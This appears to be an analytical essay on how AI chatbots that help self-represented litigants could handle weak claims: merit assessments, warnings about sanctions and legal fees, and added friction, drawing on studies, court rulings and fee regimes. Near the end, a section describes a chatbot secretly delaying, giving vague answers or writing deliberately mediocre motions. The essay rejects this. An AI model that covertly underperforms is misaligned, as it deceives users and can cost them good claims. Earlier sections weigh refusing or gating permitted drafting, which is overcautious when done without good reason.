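Current models are not very good at this, at least in a related task. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages in which a US court cites an earlier case and asked them to identify what that case had decided. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right answer with a wrong one, making "none of these" the correct response. Six chatbot-style models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, chose a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those questions.

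Here too, caution led to missed answers. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, chose a wrong answer in only 30% of the questions with no right answer. But it also abstained in 26% of the questions that had one, while each chatbot-style model did so in fewer than 8%. Combining the two kinds of model worked better. Accepting the best chatbot-style model's answer only when a model like Jev gave the same answer halved the number of wrong citations.

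Demir tested cheap models with little time to reason, so the strongest ones may do better. Matching citations also differs from judging a claim, but both tasks require a willingness to say that nothing fits, as with Dela Torre's grounds for reopening her case.

Saka's results suggest that a careful system might often have to abstain. A tuned version of Saka's system was right in 96.8% of the human rights cases it decided alone, and it sent a human 96.3% of the cases it would have got wrong. Those figures imply that it decided only about one case in six. Lera and colleagues' model was highly confident even less often. An honest chatbot might therefore have to say "I can't tell" much more often than 300 times in 1,000. It could be more confident about claims like Deysel's, where the answer depends mainly on two dates.

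### Whether candour changes minds

People tend to overrate their own side of a dispute, and there is some evidence that thinking about its weaknesses helps. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had 49 pairs of business students play the plaintiff and the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, the award was the amount a judge had already set after reading the same papers.

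In about half the pairs, both students listed the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only one of these 23 pairs (4%) failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26 (35%), though both groups were small. The gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award also fell, from about $21,800 to $4,700.

In earlier research by the same group, telling people about the bias had no effect. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. A chatbot that warns "people often overestimate their chances" would probably have no effect either. Asking "what will the other side say about the page you signed?" is more likely to work, because the user has to come up with the answer.

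But a similar exercise, listing reasons they might fail, did not make lawyers' estimates of their chances more accurate. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the least they would count as a win and estimate their chances of getting it. Some had to list the reasons first. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more experience were no better at estimating their chances. Those who were 86% to 100% sure succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

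The students had read about an invented accident that day, while the lawyers had real cases and a professional need to sound confident. A person suing without a lawyer has about as much experience as the students but may be even more attached to the case than the lawyers were. The students were also deciding whether to settle, and they might have behaved differently if they had been deciding whether to sue. I expect listing weaknesses to help some litigants a little, and it takes almost no effort to try.

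Neither experiment tested an outside opinion, which is what a chatbot would provide. Conlon and Schwardmann's study comes closer to testing one, and the advice did influence participants.

Some people reject candid advice, as Dela Torre did with her lawyer's, but others accept what a chatbot tells them too easily. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) found signs of independent checking in only 17.3% of the Reddit posts it examined by people who had used AI for legal problems. One user nearly failed to serve a defendant after relying on a court address that the AI had invented. Reddit posters may not be typical, but if most users check this little, a chatbot's candid assessment could influence them a lot, whether or not it is correct.

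### Good claims that people abandon

An assessment doesn't keep the user from going to court as long as the chatbot still offers to draft the claim. It also takes very little time, so it can help even someone with a deadline as close as Dela Torre's.

A candid assessment informs people when it is right, but it can put them off good claims when it is wrong. In the example above, a chatbot that refused every claim it judged weak would deny drafting help to the 15 people whose good claims it had misjudged. If it gave them a candid opinion instead and a third of them gave up, five good claims would never reach a judge. That is a smaller loss, but those five people might never learn that the chatbot was wrong.

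Giving reasons for an assessment helps users find out whether it is wrong. Suppose a patient asks about suing a surgeon who injured her four years ago. If the chatbot says only that her claim is weak, she can't check its reasoning. If it says the claim is probably too late because she knew about the injury at the time, she can reply that a scan revealed it six months ago. A lawyer or legal aid worker could spot the same mistake by reading the answer. Written reasons do carry some legal risk, since they may count as legal advice and an opponent may be able to obtain them.

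Mistaken assessments are hard for the provider to detect, because it rarely learns how a case ended or whether the user filed. It could ask users to report back or, with their permission, compare its past assessments with public court records. Neither method would reveal much about people who gave up before filing, whose claims leave no court record.

If people file the 85 weak claims that the chatbot called sound, those mistakes can come to light, though mostly at the defendants' expense.

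## Warnings about sanctions and costs

A merit assessment estimates how likely someone is to win, but not what a loss could cost them or what penalties they risk by filing carelessly. A chatbot can add a warning about both, but "you could face sanctions" applies to almost any court filing, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to file.

To give a useful warning, an AI system should name the conduct that courts punish and the penalty a judge would probably impose. It should estimate how likely the penalty is for this claim in this court, or say that nobody knows. It should also explain how to avoid the penalty, including how to withdraw the claim in time.

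### What a signature certifies

Anyone who files a paper in a federal civil case without a lawyer has to sign it personally. Under Rule 11 of the *Rules of Civil Procedure*, a person who files a paper certifies four things, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry:

- they have no improper purpose, such as harassing someone or running up costs;
- existing law supports their legal arguments, or they have a nonfrivolous argument for changing it;
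- they have evidence for their factual claims, or say specifically which ones they expect to find evidence for;
- they have a reasonable basis for denying the other side's facts.

None of these is a promise to win. According to the drafting committee's notes, a person can lose at summary judgment and still have had enough evidence to satisfy Rule 11. Judges should also be more tolerant of an argument for changing the law if the person labels it as one. Sincerity alone is no defence, however, because the committee wanted to eliminate what it called the "empty-head pure-heart" justification for patently frivolous arguments.

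An opponent who wants a penalty must first send the person the motion without filing it. The person then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and if they do, the opponent may not file the motion. A threatening letter does not start the 21 days. The committee also tells lawyers not to use these motions to frighten people out of claims that are "fairly debatable". A chatbot that makes vague threats about sanctions could have the same effect.

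The 21-day period does not apply when a judge acts without a motion. The judge orders the person to explain the filing, and can impose a penalty even if the person withdraws it, though withdrawing should count in their favour. In November 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of North Carolina (2025) gave self-represented debtors one week to appear and explain a series of filings that seemed to be AI-generated. But without a motion, a judge cannot fine a plaintiff who dropped the case before the judge ordered them to explain the filing. Plaintiffs can usually drop a federal case without permission until the defendant answers the complaint or asks for summary judgment.

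Self-represented people have to meet the same standard as lawyers, but judges can take their lack of training and their finances into account. Any penalty must be no harsher than deterrence requires. A judge can fine self-represented people for making a frivolous legal argument, but cannot fine a client whose lawyer made it.

Rule 11 applies only in federal courts, and states have their own rules. In New York State courts, for example, a judge can order a person who engages in frivolous conduct to reimburse the other side's resulting expenses and legal fees.

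### Who pays when a claim fails

Under the "American rule", each side pays its own lawyers. The main exceptions are contracts that make the loser pay, bad faith, and statutes that shift legal fees from one side to the other. Even when no exception applies, a losing plaintiff may owe the winner smaller court costs, such as the price of transcripts.

One such statute is Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. A worker who wins under it normally recovers legal fees. In *Christiansburg Garment Co. v. EEOC* (1978), a company that had defeated a discrimination suit by a federal agency argued that winning employers should recover their fees just as easily. The agency argued that they should recover them only if the plaintiff had acted in bad faith. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions and held that a losing plaintiff pays the employer's fees only if the claim was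 "frivolous, unreasonable, or without foundation", or if the plaintiff kept going after it clearly became so. The Court cautioned judges against assuming that a claim was unreasonable because it failed, since decisive facts may not emerge until discovery or trial.

The test is even more forgiving for people without lawyers. An Illinois prisoner who had admitted drinking homemade alcohol sued prison officers, partly because they had put him in segregation for two days before giving him a hearing. The trial judge dismissed the case and ordered him to pay $400 towards the officers' legal fees. In *Hughes v. Rowe* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court cancelled that order and reinstated the segregation claim. The Court held that losing a motion to dismiss does not justify a fee award, and that judges should rarely make one against a prisoner who has no lawyer. Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that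 the man's admissions meant his claim could not have succeeded from the outset. In *Houston v. Norton* (Lucero, 2000), a federal appeals court relied on *Hughes* when it reversed a fee award against another self-represented civil rights plaintiff.

The prisoner also ignored an order to explain why he should not pay, and the judge then made the award. A practical warning would therefore include advice to answer every court order.

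In England and Wales, the loser of an ordinary civil case normally pays most of the winner's reasonable legal costs, which can exceed the sum in dispute. But in small claims, usually those worth up to £10,000, the loser generally owes only court fees and limited fixed amounts, unless they behaved unreasonably. Special rules also protect most people who sue over personal injuries. Employment tribunals seldom order the loser to pay, though they can if a party acted unreasonably or their case had no reasonable prospect of success. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which rejected Branden Deysel's application, takes a similar approach.

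Suppose a chatbot gives everyone the same warning: "If you lose, you may have to pay the other side's legal fees."

| Claim | What the loser usually pays | The generic warning |
|---|---|---|
| A US homeowner sues a contractor, and their contract does not mention legal fees | Own expenses and minor court costs | Misleading |
| The same, but the contract makes the loser pay | The winner's legal fees | Too weak |
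| A US worker brings an arguable Title VII claim | Own expenses and minor court costs | Misleading, and omits that a winner normally recovers fees |
| An English business sues a supplier for £60,000 | Most of the winner's legal costs | Too weak |
| An English worker brings an arguable tribunal claim | Own expenses | Misleading |

The word "may" keeps the warning true in all five cases, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the risk is remote or almost certain. To give a more specific warning, a chatbot needs to know the court and the type of claim and, in a contract dispute, to see the contract.

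### What judges have penalised

Most of the recently reported penalties against self-represented people who used AI were for invented or misdescribed citations. In *Obi v. Cook County*, a federal judge in Illinois initially did not penalize a woman for a brief containing at least 17 fabricated cases, quotations and other statements. When a later motion contained 13 more, the judge fined her $5,000, according to *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026) on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

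Paul Kimmel, the defendant in a Michigan case, received a warning in August 2025 and then cited dozens more fake or misrepresented cases. That December the judge fined him $2,900, or $100 for each of 29 false citations, and promised to double the rate next time. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025) quotes the judge as saying that "occasional accidental misquotes" are not punishable.

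In another Michigan case, a magistrate judge warned Michael Jarrus and his mother that each faulty AI citation might cost them $200. They objected to the warning in a document that misdescribed three real cases and still contained the chatbot's phrase "Here's the revised Paragraph 2". The judge fined them $300 each, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions* (2025). Both had fee waivers, and the judge recognised that fines may not work on people who cannot pay. But Jarrus was spending about $20 a month on ChatGPT Plus, so the judge concluded he could afford something.

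Some courts have made people pay their opponents' legal fees instead. An Arizona court ordered a man in a dispute over his mother's estate to pay his sibling's legal fees because his brief contained six inaccurate citations (Mealey's, *Arizona Court Hits Pro Se Appellant With Attorney Fees For AI Errors*, 2026). In August 2026, a California appeals court ordered a married couple to pay their opponents' fees for the whole appeal over non-existent authorities and fabricated quotations (California Courts, *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations*, 2026). A lower court will set the amount, which could well exceed the typical fine.

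These penalties were not for bringing a weak claim, and Kimmel had not brought the case at all. A judge fined Oscar Brownfield, an Oklahoma substitute teacher and wrestling coach, $500 for fictitious cases in a motion while he was preparing for trial on his claim that a school district had illegally removed him. The district had asked for $7,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026).

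Examples of AI users being penalized for meritless claims are harder to find. The clearest is a $10,000 penalty for a frivolous appeal in Missouri in 2024, but that appeal also cited invented cases.

A chatbot should distinguish the risk of being fined for a weak claim from the risk of being fined for fake citations. Fake citations can get a person fined even if their claim is strong, and someone whose claim is weak but arguable can avoid a fine by filing honestly and accurately. Since the fake citations often come from the chatbot itself, it would do more good by checking each case against a legal database, or leaving out cases it cannot confirm, than by warning the user.

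Fines are also less common than these stories suggest. Charlotin's database has 35 entries for self-represented people dated from March 31 to April 8, 2026, most of them American. In 25 of them, the judge issued a warning or a reprimand, or did nothing. Four people lost their cases, and in some of those cases the citations were at least part of the reason. Two people, including one of those four, faced orders to pay costs. None of the entries records an ordinary fine. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) likewise found that New York's state judges were not imposing large fines on people without lawyers.

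Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings leads to a penalty. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 885 American entries for self-represented people in Charlotin's database in October 2026. That is about 2% of the self-represented federal cases filed in 2025 alone, even though the entries also cover state courts and several years. The database is incomplete and many errors surely go unnoticed, so 2% is not the actual penalty rate. Still, the count suggests that "you will probably be fined" would be false for most users.

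### What courts tell people who use AI

Some courts now publish warnings. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia, in its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, strongly encourages self-represented people to be cautious with tools such as ChatGPT. It reminds them that they are responsible for the accuracy of the facts and legal authorities they cite, and that penalties could include dismissal of the lawsuit. The notice also reprints the four certifications from Rule 11.

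The mention of dismissal is useful because losing the case may matter far more to a plaintiff than a fine. But the notice omits the 21-day period, how often judges impose penalties, and how large those penalties are. It covers frivolous arguments only in the rule's own legal language, which many readers will skip.

One federal judge in Florida requires everyone, with or without a lawyer, to certify at the end of each filing either that they did not use generative AI or that a human checked what it wrote. The order, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, makes people think about accuracy when they file.

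A judge can also warn a litigant about a specific mistake and the consequence of repeating it. In May 2025, an Oklahoma federal judge noticed that a self-represented woman had cited a case that did not seem to exist. He told her that doing it again "will result in sanctions up to and including dismissal", according to a list of court orders kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. A chatbot can give a similar warning by pointing to the risky sentence in a draft.

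### When a weak claim is worth filing

Suppose a woman has a 5% chance of winning $20,000 in federal court and will do all the work herself. Filing cost $405 until December 1, 2026, when a $6 increase in the Judicial Conference's *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules* brought it to $411. If she has no risk of paying the defendant's lawyers, her expected gain is:

0.05 × $20,000 − $411 = $589

Now add a 10% chance that she will have to pay $15,000 towards the defendant's legal fees:

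$589 − 0.10 × $15,000 = −$911

In purely financial terms, filing makes sense in the first case but not in the second. To break even, she would need about a 2% chance of winning in the first case and nearly 10% in the second. If she always had to pay the $15,000 when she lost, as she might in England, she would need about 44%.

The first result suggests that honest warnings about costs may not stop weak lawsuits. Under the American rule, such a warning may show a person that a claim with a 5% chance of success is worth filing. The calculation leaves out the defendant, who might spend $15,000 on a case that is worth $589 to the plaintiff. It also leaves out the plaintiff's time. At $15 an hour, 40 hours of work would use up the entire expected gain.

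A 10% risk of paying the other side's fees is too high an estimate for most arguable claims, at least without a fee clause in a contract. If the risk is 1%, those fees cost her $150 on average, and filing is still worth $439. If her claim is frivolous, with no chance of winning and a 10% chance of a fee award against her, she would lose $1,911 on average. An accurate warning therefore discourages frivolous claims much more than arguable ones, unlike a generic warning, which is the same for both.

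Averages can hide what matters most to a particular person. With a 10% risk, she will probably never receive a bill, but she might receive one for $15,000. Someone with modest savings could reasonably refuse that gamble even if the average were in her favour, while someone with no savings may not care, because the defendant could never collect.

### Whether people heed warnings

No experiment seems to have tested whether a chatbot's warning about costs or sanctions stops people from filing weak claims. Indirect evidence suggests that general disclaimers do little. Deysel ignored ChatGPT's advice to consult a lawyer or a union, and a general warning about bias had no effect in the settlement experiments.

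Some people repeat their mistakes even after a judge warns them. Obi, Kimmel and the Jarruses all did, and the Jarruses had been told what the penalty would be. But these cases are a biased sample, because judges have no reason to write again about people who heed a warning. A fairer test would follow everyone warned in a given month and count how many repeated the mistake. Charlotin's database would be a good place to start, since 13 of the 35 entries above record a warning.

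The number of court decisions about AI fabrications has grown quickly despite the publicity. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the worldwide total at 712, with about 90% from 2025, and by October 2026 Charlotin had listed 2,184. This growth doesn't prove that warnings fail, because more people were using AI, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned what to look for.

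The history of Rule 11 gives another reason for doubt. The original version, from the 1930s, required a signature, but by 1983 the drafting committee had concluded that it was not deterring abuse. Judges had been reluctant to impose penalties, so the committee made them compulsory for violations. Ten years later it made them optional again and added the 21-day period, because it had found that people were sometimes reluctant to abandon a doubtful argument when doing so might look like an admission of guilt. The threat of sanctions can therefore prolong a weak claim if there is no safe way to withdraw it.

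Brownfield's case suggests that a specific and imminent threat can work better. He completed an $1,800 course on AI hallucinations and ethics while the school district's request for $7,000 was pending, or at least before the judge fined him. The course cost more than three times the eventual fine. He then tried to have the fine cancelled, which suggests he wasn't chastened, but he had spent time and money learning to avoid the mistake.

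### Cautious people and determined ones

A serious objection to warnings is that they may deter the wrong people. A cautious woman with a good discrimination claim may read about fee awards and give up, while someone who has already ignored two judges' warnings carries on. The justices in *Christiansburg* similarly worried that awarding fees whenever a plaintiff lost could discourage "all but the most airtight claims." A chatbot that exaggerates the risk could have the same effect even where judges follow the law.

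The evidence above supports only half of this objection. Some determined litigants clearly ignore warnings, but nobody has measured how many cautious people with good claims give up because of them.

A specific warning should reduce the problem. For a woman with a reasonable Title VII claim, it might read:

> Filing will cost you $411. If you lose, you may owe your employer for things like transcripts, but you'd have to pay its lawyers only if the judge found your claim frivolous. I'd guess the chance of that is about one in a hundred, because you have the email about your pregnancy, but I'm not basing that number on statistics. When judges fine people, it's mostly for citing cases that don't exist. I've confirmed the four cases in this draft, but I'd still like you to open each link before you sign. If the company's lawyers send you a motion for sanctions, it's important not to ignore it,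 because you normally have 21 days to withdraw whatever they object to.

This might reassure her, because many people assume the loser always pays. A person with a frivolous claim should get a much less comforting message, with a higher figure and the reason for it.

This reply only partly answers the objection, though. People often give small risks more weight than they deserve, so some will stop reading at "pay its lawyers". The figure of one in a hundred is a guess, and a chatbot that misjudges the claim will also misjudge the risk. Telling people about the 21-day period may even encourage someone who wants to file a hopeless suit, demand a settlement and withdraw if the defendant fights back. It is still right to tell them, because the period is part of the law and a prompt withdrawal ends the defendant's expense sooner than if the plaintiff persisted with a bad claim.

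A warning takes only seconds to read, so it barely affects access to the court if the chatbot still offers to draft the claim. The warning is informative as long as it is true for the user's court and type of claim.

A provider can find errors in warnings more easily than errors in merit assessments. It can check whether losing Title VII plaintiffs usually pay the employer's lawyers without knowing how a case ended. A lawyer could review the chatbot's standard statements about fees and penalties for each court and test them on invented cases like the five in the table. The estimate of risk in a particular case would still be much harder to check.

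## Added friction before filing

A user can read a warning in seconds and ignore it, as Branden Deysel ignored ChatGPT's advice to see a lawyer. Friction is harder to ignore, because the user has to spend time, effort or money before going on. It doesn't forbid anything. A chatbot could add it in several forms:

- a confirmation step, such as asking whether the user still wants the motion after reading the assessment;
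- a waiting period, such as offering the draft tomorrow;
- required answers or documents, such as the signed release or the judge's last order;
- partial drafting, in which the chatbot writes part of the document and the user supplies the rest, especially the facts;
- a limit on volume, such as two new motions a week in one case.

Nobody seems to have tested any of these on people preparing lawsuits. But governments have been making it harder to sue for decades, mostly by charging fees, and there is good evidence on which claims people stop filing as a result.

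### Everyone, or only some users

A provider can require an extra step of every user, or only when something suggests that the claim is weak or that a court has already dealt with it. In the earlier example, 150 of 1,000 people have good claims, and a chatbot classifies 90% of each kind correctly. If the extra step makes one person in ten give up and everyone has to complete it, 15 good claims and 85 weak ones are dropped. If only the 780 people whose claims the chatbot classifies as weak have to complete it, about 77 weak claims are dropped and only one or two good ones.

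Targeting looks much better on these numbers, but it relies on the chatbot's opinion of the claim. Repetition is a safer trigger because, if a judge has already rejected the same argument, the chatbot can act on the judge's view of the claim instead of its own.

The example also assumes that people with good and weak claims give up equally often, which may be too optimistic.

### Employment tribunal fees

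Until July 2013, workers in Great Britain could take a claim to an employment tribunal for free. The government then began charging £390 for simple claims, such as those for unpaid wages, and £1,200 for complex ones, such as unfair dismissal and discrimination. Claimants paid part of the fee when they filed and the rest before the hearing. The government mainly wanted to move some of the cost of tribunals from taxpayers to the people using them, but it also wanted to encourage early settlements and discourage weak or vexatious claims.

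The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and the UK Supreme Court described their effects in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). The number of claims that tribunals accepted fell by 66% to 70%, and simple claims fell by more than complex ones. The government had assumed a fall of between 1% and 5% for every £100 charged, so it would have expected the £390 fee to remove at most about a fifth of simple claims. According to the government's own review, the improving economy would have reduced individual claims by only about 8%.

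The success rate of claims fell after the fees were introduced, although it should have risen if the fees had mainly removed weak claims. The government accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead. Employers settling the strongest claims before they were filed could also have lowered the success rate, but the share of cases settled through Acas, the state conciliation service, did not rise. Some employers were reportedly delaying talks to see whether the worker would pay the fee.

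The fees did remove small claims. Before the fees came in, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards under £3,000. By 2015/16 only 8% did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760.

Some arithmetic helps to explain this. Tribunals normally ordered a losing employer to refund the fee, but only about half of successful claimants ever received their full award. Suppose one worker has a 75% chance of winning £500 in unpaid wages, and another has a 10% chance of winning £30,000 for discrimination. If half of winners receive everything, including the refund, and the rest receive nothing, their expected gains are:

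- wages: 0.375 × £500 − 0.625 × £390 = −£56
- discrimination: 0.05 × £30,000 − 0.95 × £1,200 = £360

The fees make the strong claim a bad bet and leave the weak one worth bringing.

The government had expected 77% of claimants to get a full or partial fee waiver, but by 2016 about 29% did. A couple with £3,000 in savings had to pay the full fee for an ordinary claim, whatever their income.

All seven judges agreed that the fees were unlawful because they effectively prevented access to justice. They held that even an affordable fee can do this if it makes bringing a claim futile or irrational. According to the Law Gazette, they also found the fees indirectly discriminatory.

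A chatbot that requires effort from everyone would have a similar problem. Spending two hours answering questions is reasonable for the homeowner who lost $25,000, but a tenant owed a $300 deposit may decide that the money isn't worth the time, however strong the claim. Lawyers are also least likely to take these small claims.

### Prisoners who sue

In 1996 the US Congress made it harder for prisoners to sue by passing the Prison Litigation Reform Act. Even prisoners with no money now have to pay the filing fee eventually, in instalments. They must complete the prison's own grievance procedure before suing, and the Act limits their damages and what their lawyers can recover. Under its three-strikes rule, a prisoner who has had three cases or appeals dismissed as frivolous or malicious, or for failing to state a claim, must pay the whole fee in advance unless they are in imminent danger of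 serious physical injury.

Schlanger (2015), in *Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Enters Adulthood*, reports that prisoners filed 39,053 federal civil rights cases in 1995 and 26,095 in 1997. By 2012 the number was 22,662, although there were far more prisoners, so the rate had dropped from 24.6 cases per 1,000 prisoners to 10.2. The change varied widely between states, with Iowa's rate falling by 88% and New York's rising slightly. Schlanger leaves the reasons for these differences to future research.

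Wins declined along with filings. If the Act had removed only hopeless cases, the number of wins would have stayed about the same. Schlanger concludes that the Act undermined prisoners' ability to bring, settle and win lawsuits. But the fee may not be the main reason, because many other rules changed at the same time. For example, a prisoner with a good claim can lose it by making a mistake in the grievance procedure.

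The three-strikes rule is better targeted than the general fee because it depends on what judges have already decided about the prisoner's cases. But it counts every failure to state a claim. As the justices explained in *Neitzke*, a complaint can fail to state a claim even when the legal question was close, so a prisoner can run out of strikes by losing three arguable cases. A chatbot that counts all of a user's past losses would make the same mistake. It should count only findings that a claim was frivolous or that a court had already decided it.

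The exception for physical danger is worth copying. A chatbot that normally limits a frequent litigant should still help at once with, say, an application for a protective order against a violent partner.

### A doctor's signature

More than half of US states require patients who sue for malpractice to obtain a statement from a medical expert that the claim has merit. Unlike a fee, this hurdle depends directly on the strength of the claim. The American Medical Association says the laws remove baseless claims while letting well-founded ones continue. Its article *State affidavit-of-merit requirements must apply in federal courts too* (Henry, 2025) cites research in which 65% of malpractice claims were dropped, withdrawn or dismissed. However, that figure doesn't compare places with and without the requirement, and the association represents doctors, who have an obvious interest in the question.

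The independent evidence is thin. *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016) reviewed eight common state reforms for a US government advisory body, and its summary drew firm conclusions about seven of them but not about certificates of merit. It found that panels that screen claims before trial had no significant effect on how many people claimed. A larger review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), found reasonably clear evidence that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce claims, but the effects of other reforms were mostly unclear.

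In Arizona's Maricopa County, malpractice filings dropped from 446 in 2005 to 323 in 2006, after the state introduced its affidavit of merit requirement. Markle (2017), in *How Affidavit of Merit Requirements Are Ruining Arizona's Medical Liability System*, points out that nobody knows whether the missing suits were frivolous. Patients may have been unable to afford an expert, or doctors may have made fewer mistakes. Arizona also passed the law in 2004, which makes it harder to attribute the later drop to the law. In Oklahoma, where a statement cost between $500 and $5,000, the state's highest court struck down a similar law, partly because it put a price on access to the courts.

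Harold Berk's case shows how a merit requirement can fail. Berk broke his ankle on a trip to Delaware and alleged that hospital staff twisted it while forcing his leg into a protective boot. He later needed surgery. Delaware law gave him a short extension to find a medical professional who would support his claim, but he couldn't find one in time, and a federal judge dismissed the suit. In January 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Berk v. Choy*. It held that Delaware's requirement does not apply in federal court because federal rules require only a short, plain statement of the claim at the start, not evidence. The justices acknowledged that this makes it relatively easy to put defendants through discovery over claims that will probably fail.

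Berk's trouble finding a signature is weak evidence of whether he had a good claim. A chatbot that required a lawyer's approval before drafting anything would create the same obstacle, which could be hard to overcome, judging by Nan Zhong's 80 approaches. Asking users for a document they already have, such as a contract or a dismissal letter, takes much less effort and is often more informative.

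### Deposits set by a judge

Employment tribunals in Great Britain have a more precise tool than the fees the court struck down. If a judge thinks a particular allegation or argument has little reasonable prospect of success, the judge can order the party to pay a deposit of up to £1,000 to continue with it. The judge must first make reasonable enquiries into what the party can afford. If the party doesn't pay, the tribunal strikes out that allegation or argument, but the rest of the case can go on.

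If a claimant pays the deposit and then loses for substantially the reasons the judge gave, the deposit normally goes to the other side, and the claimant may also have to pay legal costs. Otherwise the tribunal returns the deposit.

A worker with an excellent discrimination claim paid the same general fee as one with a hopeless claim. A deposit applies only after a judge has looked at the claim's merit, and a claimant who proves the judge wrong can get the money back. The UK Supreme Court noted in the UNISON case that European judges scrutinise financial barriers especially closely when the barriers are unrelated to a claim's merit.

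A chatbot cannot give people back their lost time, and it has heard only one side. It can still use most of the method by looking at the claim first, explaining what seems wrong with it, keeping the added step small, and dropping that step as soon as the user gives a good answer. If the patient injured by a surgeon four years ago says that a scan revealed the damage in March, that should be enough for the chatbot to start drafting.

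### Prompts to think again

Software companies have better evidence on small interruptions. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment with 219,052 Twitter users who had each tried to post a reply that an algorithm classified as offensive. Half saw a prompt that showed the reply and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway.

Users sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over the whole experiment, people who saw prompts sent 6% fewer offensive replies than those who didn't, and the total number of replies did not fall. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

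People cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt, and a smaller share each time after that. But the most frequent offenders cancelled as often as everyone else on their first prompt, which suggests that even they may pause once.

The effect is probably weaker for lawsuits than for tweets. An angry reply takes seconds to write and the anger may pass just as quickly, but someone who has been fighting an insurer for two years is unlikely to change their mind because they have to click a button. Twitter's algorithm was also unusually reliable. Five people judged each reply in a sample it had flagged, and in 95% of cases a majority of them found the reply toxic. No chatbot can identify weak claims that well from one side's story.

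Some Twitter users also made only superficial changes to their replies. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 became less offensive, but 23 had no real change and 18 merely disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. A litigant who learns that the word "settled" triggers a confirmation step can similarly leave it out. The step takes so little effort that it may still be worth including at least once, but a provider should expect a small effect.

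### Letting the user supply the facts

Partial drafting could improve good claims as well as discourage bad ones. For an age discrimination complaint, the chatbot might write the sections on the relevant law and the court's power to hear the case, then leave blanks for what the manager said, when, and who heard it, rather than inventing plausible details.

Requiring users to supply the facts addresses a weakness that judges have found in AI-written complaints. The Arizona man whose first complaint cited plenty of law but alleged no facts had to start again without AI. If a chatbot had required facts from him, he might have produced a complaint that a judge could assess, or found that he had nothing to allege. Either result would have been better for him than a polished complaint without facts. The requirement also makes it harder to file an invented story by accident, although it won't stop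 a user who is prepared to lie.

Making people write all the prose themselves is a worse version of the same idea. It screens for writing ability, and many people use a chatbot because they have trouble writing. The user still supplies every fact if the chatbot asks short questions, accepts spoken answers in any language it understands, and turns the answers into clear paragraphs for the user to check.

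### The first motion and the twentieth

The best step also depends on how far a dispute has gone. Graciela Dela Torre filed her motion to reopen a settled case two days before the deadline, and Nippon says 21 more motions followed in the same case.

| Step | At the first motion | At the twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | She would probably have confirmed | Probably no effect after so many repeats |
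| A week's wait | She would have missed the deadline | Little harm, but she could have used another tool |
| Asking for the settlement agreement | Would have revealed the release within minutes | Nothing new to learn |
| Asking for new facts | Would have exposed the lack of new evidence | Useful only if something had changed |
| Asking for the last order | Would have confirmed that the case was over | Would have revealed whether the judge had ruled on her motion |
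| A limit on volume | No effect | Would have postponed or prevented the draft |

For the first motion, answering the three requests for information could have taken her 15 minutes, and she could still have filed on time. The requests might not have changed her mind, but she would have had to say what she had discovered since the settlement that she could not have found before. That answer mattered more to her chances than anything in the draft.

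By the twentieth motion, the chatbot would have helped most by asking her for the court's last order. Her answer would have shown whether she should wait for a ruling or consider an appeal, and the chatbot would not have had to judge her claim itself.

A simple limit on the number of documents would be easier to run but would often restrict people who need to file. Someone whose opponent files five motions in a week may need to answer all five and could lose the case by missing one. So a limit should exempt replies to the other side, responses to court orders, and appeals. It should apply mainly to new requests, and most strictly in cases a court has closed.

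Limits also require the chatbot to have access to earlier conversations. If she used a new conversation for each motion, a chatbot without that access would have treated the twentieth as the first. A provider could link conversations in one account, but some users won't want it to keep a record of their legal troubles, and a determined litigant can open a second account. Courts have fewer of these problems because every filing arrives at the same docket.

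### Hidden friction

A chatbot could also slow down, give vague answers or write a deliberately mediocre motion without telling the user. This has some appeal for a provider because users can't argue with a step they don't know about or learn how to get around it.

Hidden friction is much worse than open friction. A user who knows that the chatbot won't write a strong draft can try another tool or ask a legal aid office, but one who doesn't know will file the bad draft and may lose a good claim because of it. The judge then rules on a case that the chatbot has secretly weakened, which interferes with the court's decision more than a refusal to draft would. Hidden delay is also dangerous near a deadline, because the user can't plan around it. Anthropic's constitution already prohibits its Claude models from secretly doing poor work.

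A better way to address the worry about evasion is to tell users about a check without disclosing everything that triggers it, as banks do when they hold a suspicious payment. A chatbot could say, "This case looks closed, so I need to see the judge's last order before I draft another motion." The user then knows what is happening and how to continue.

### People for whom a step is harder

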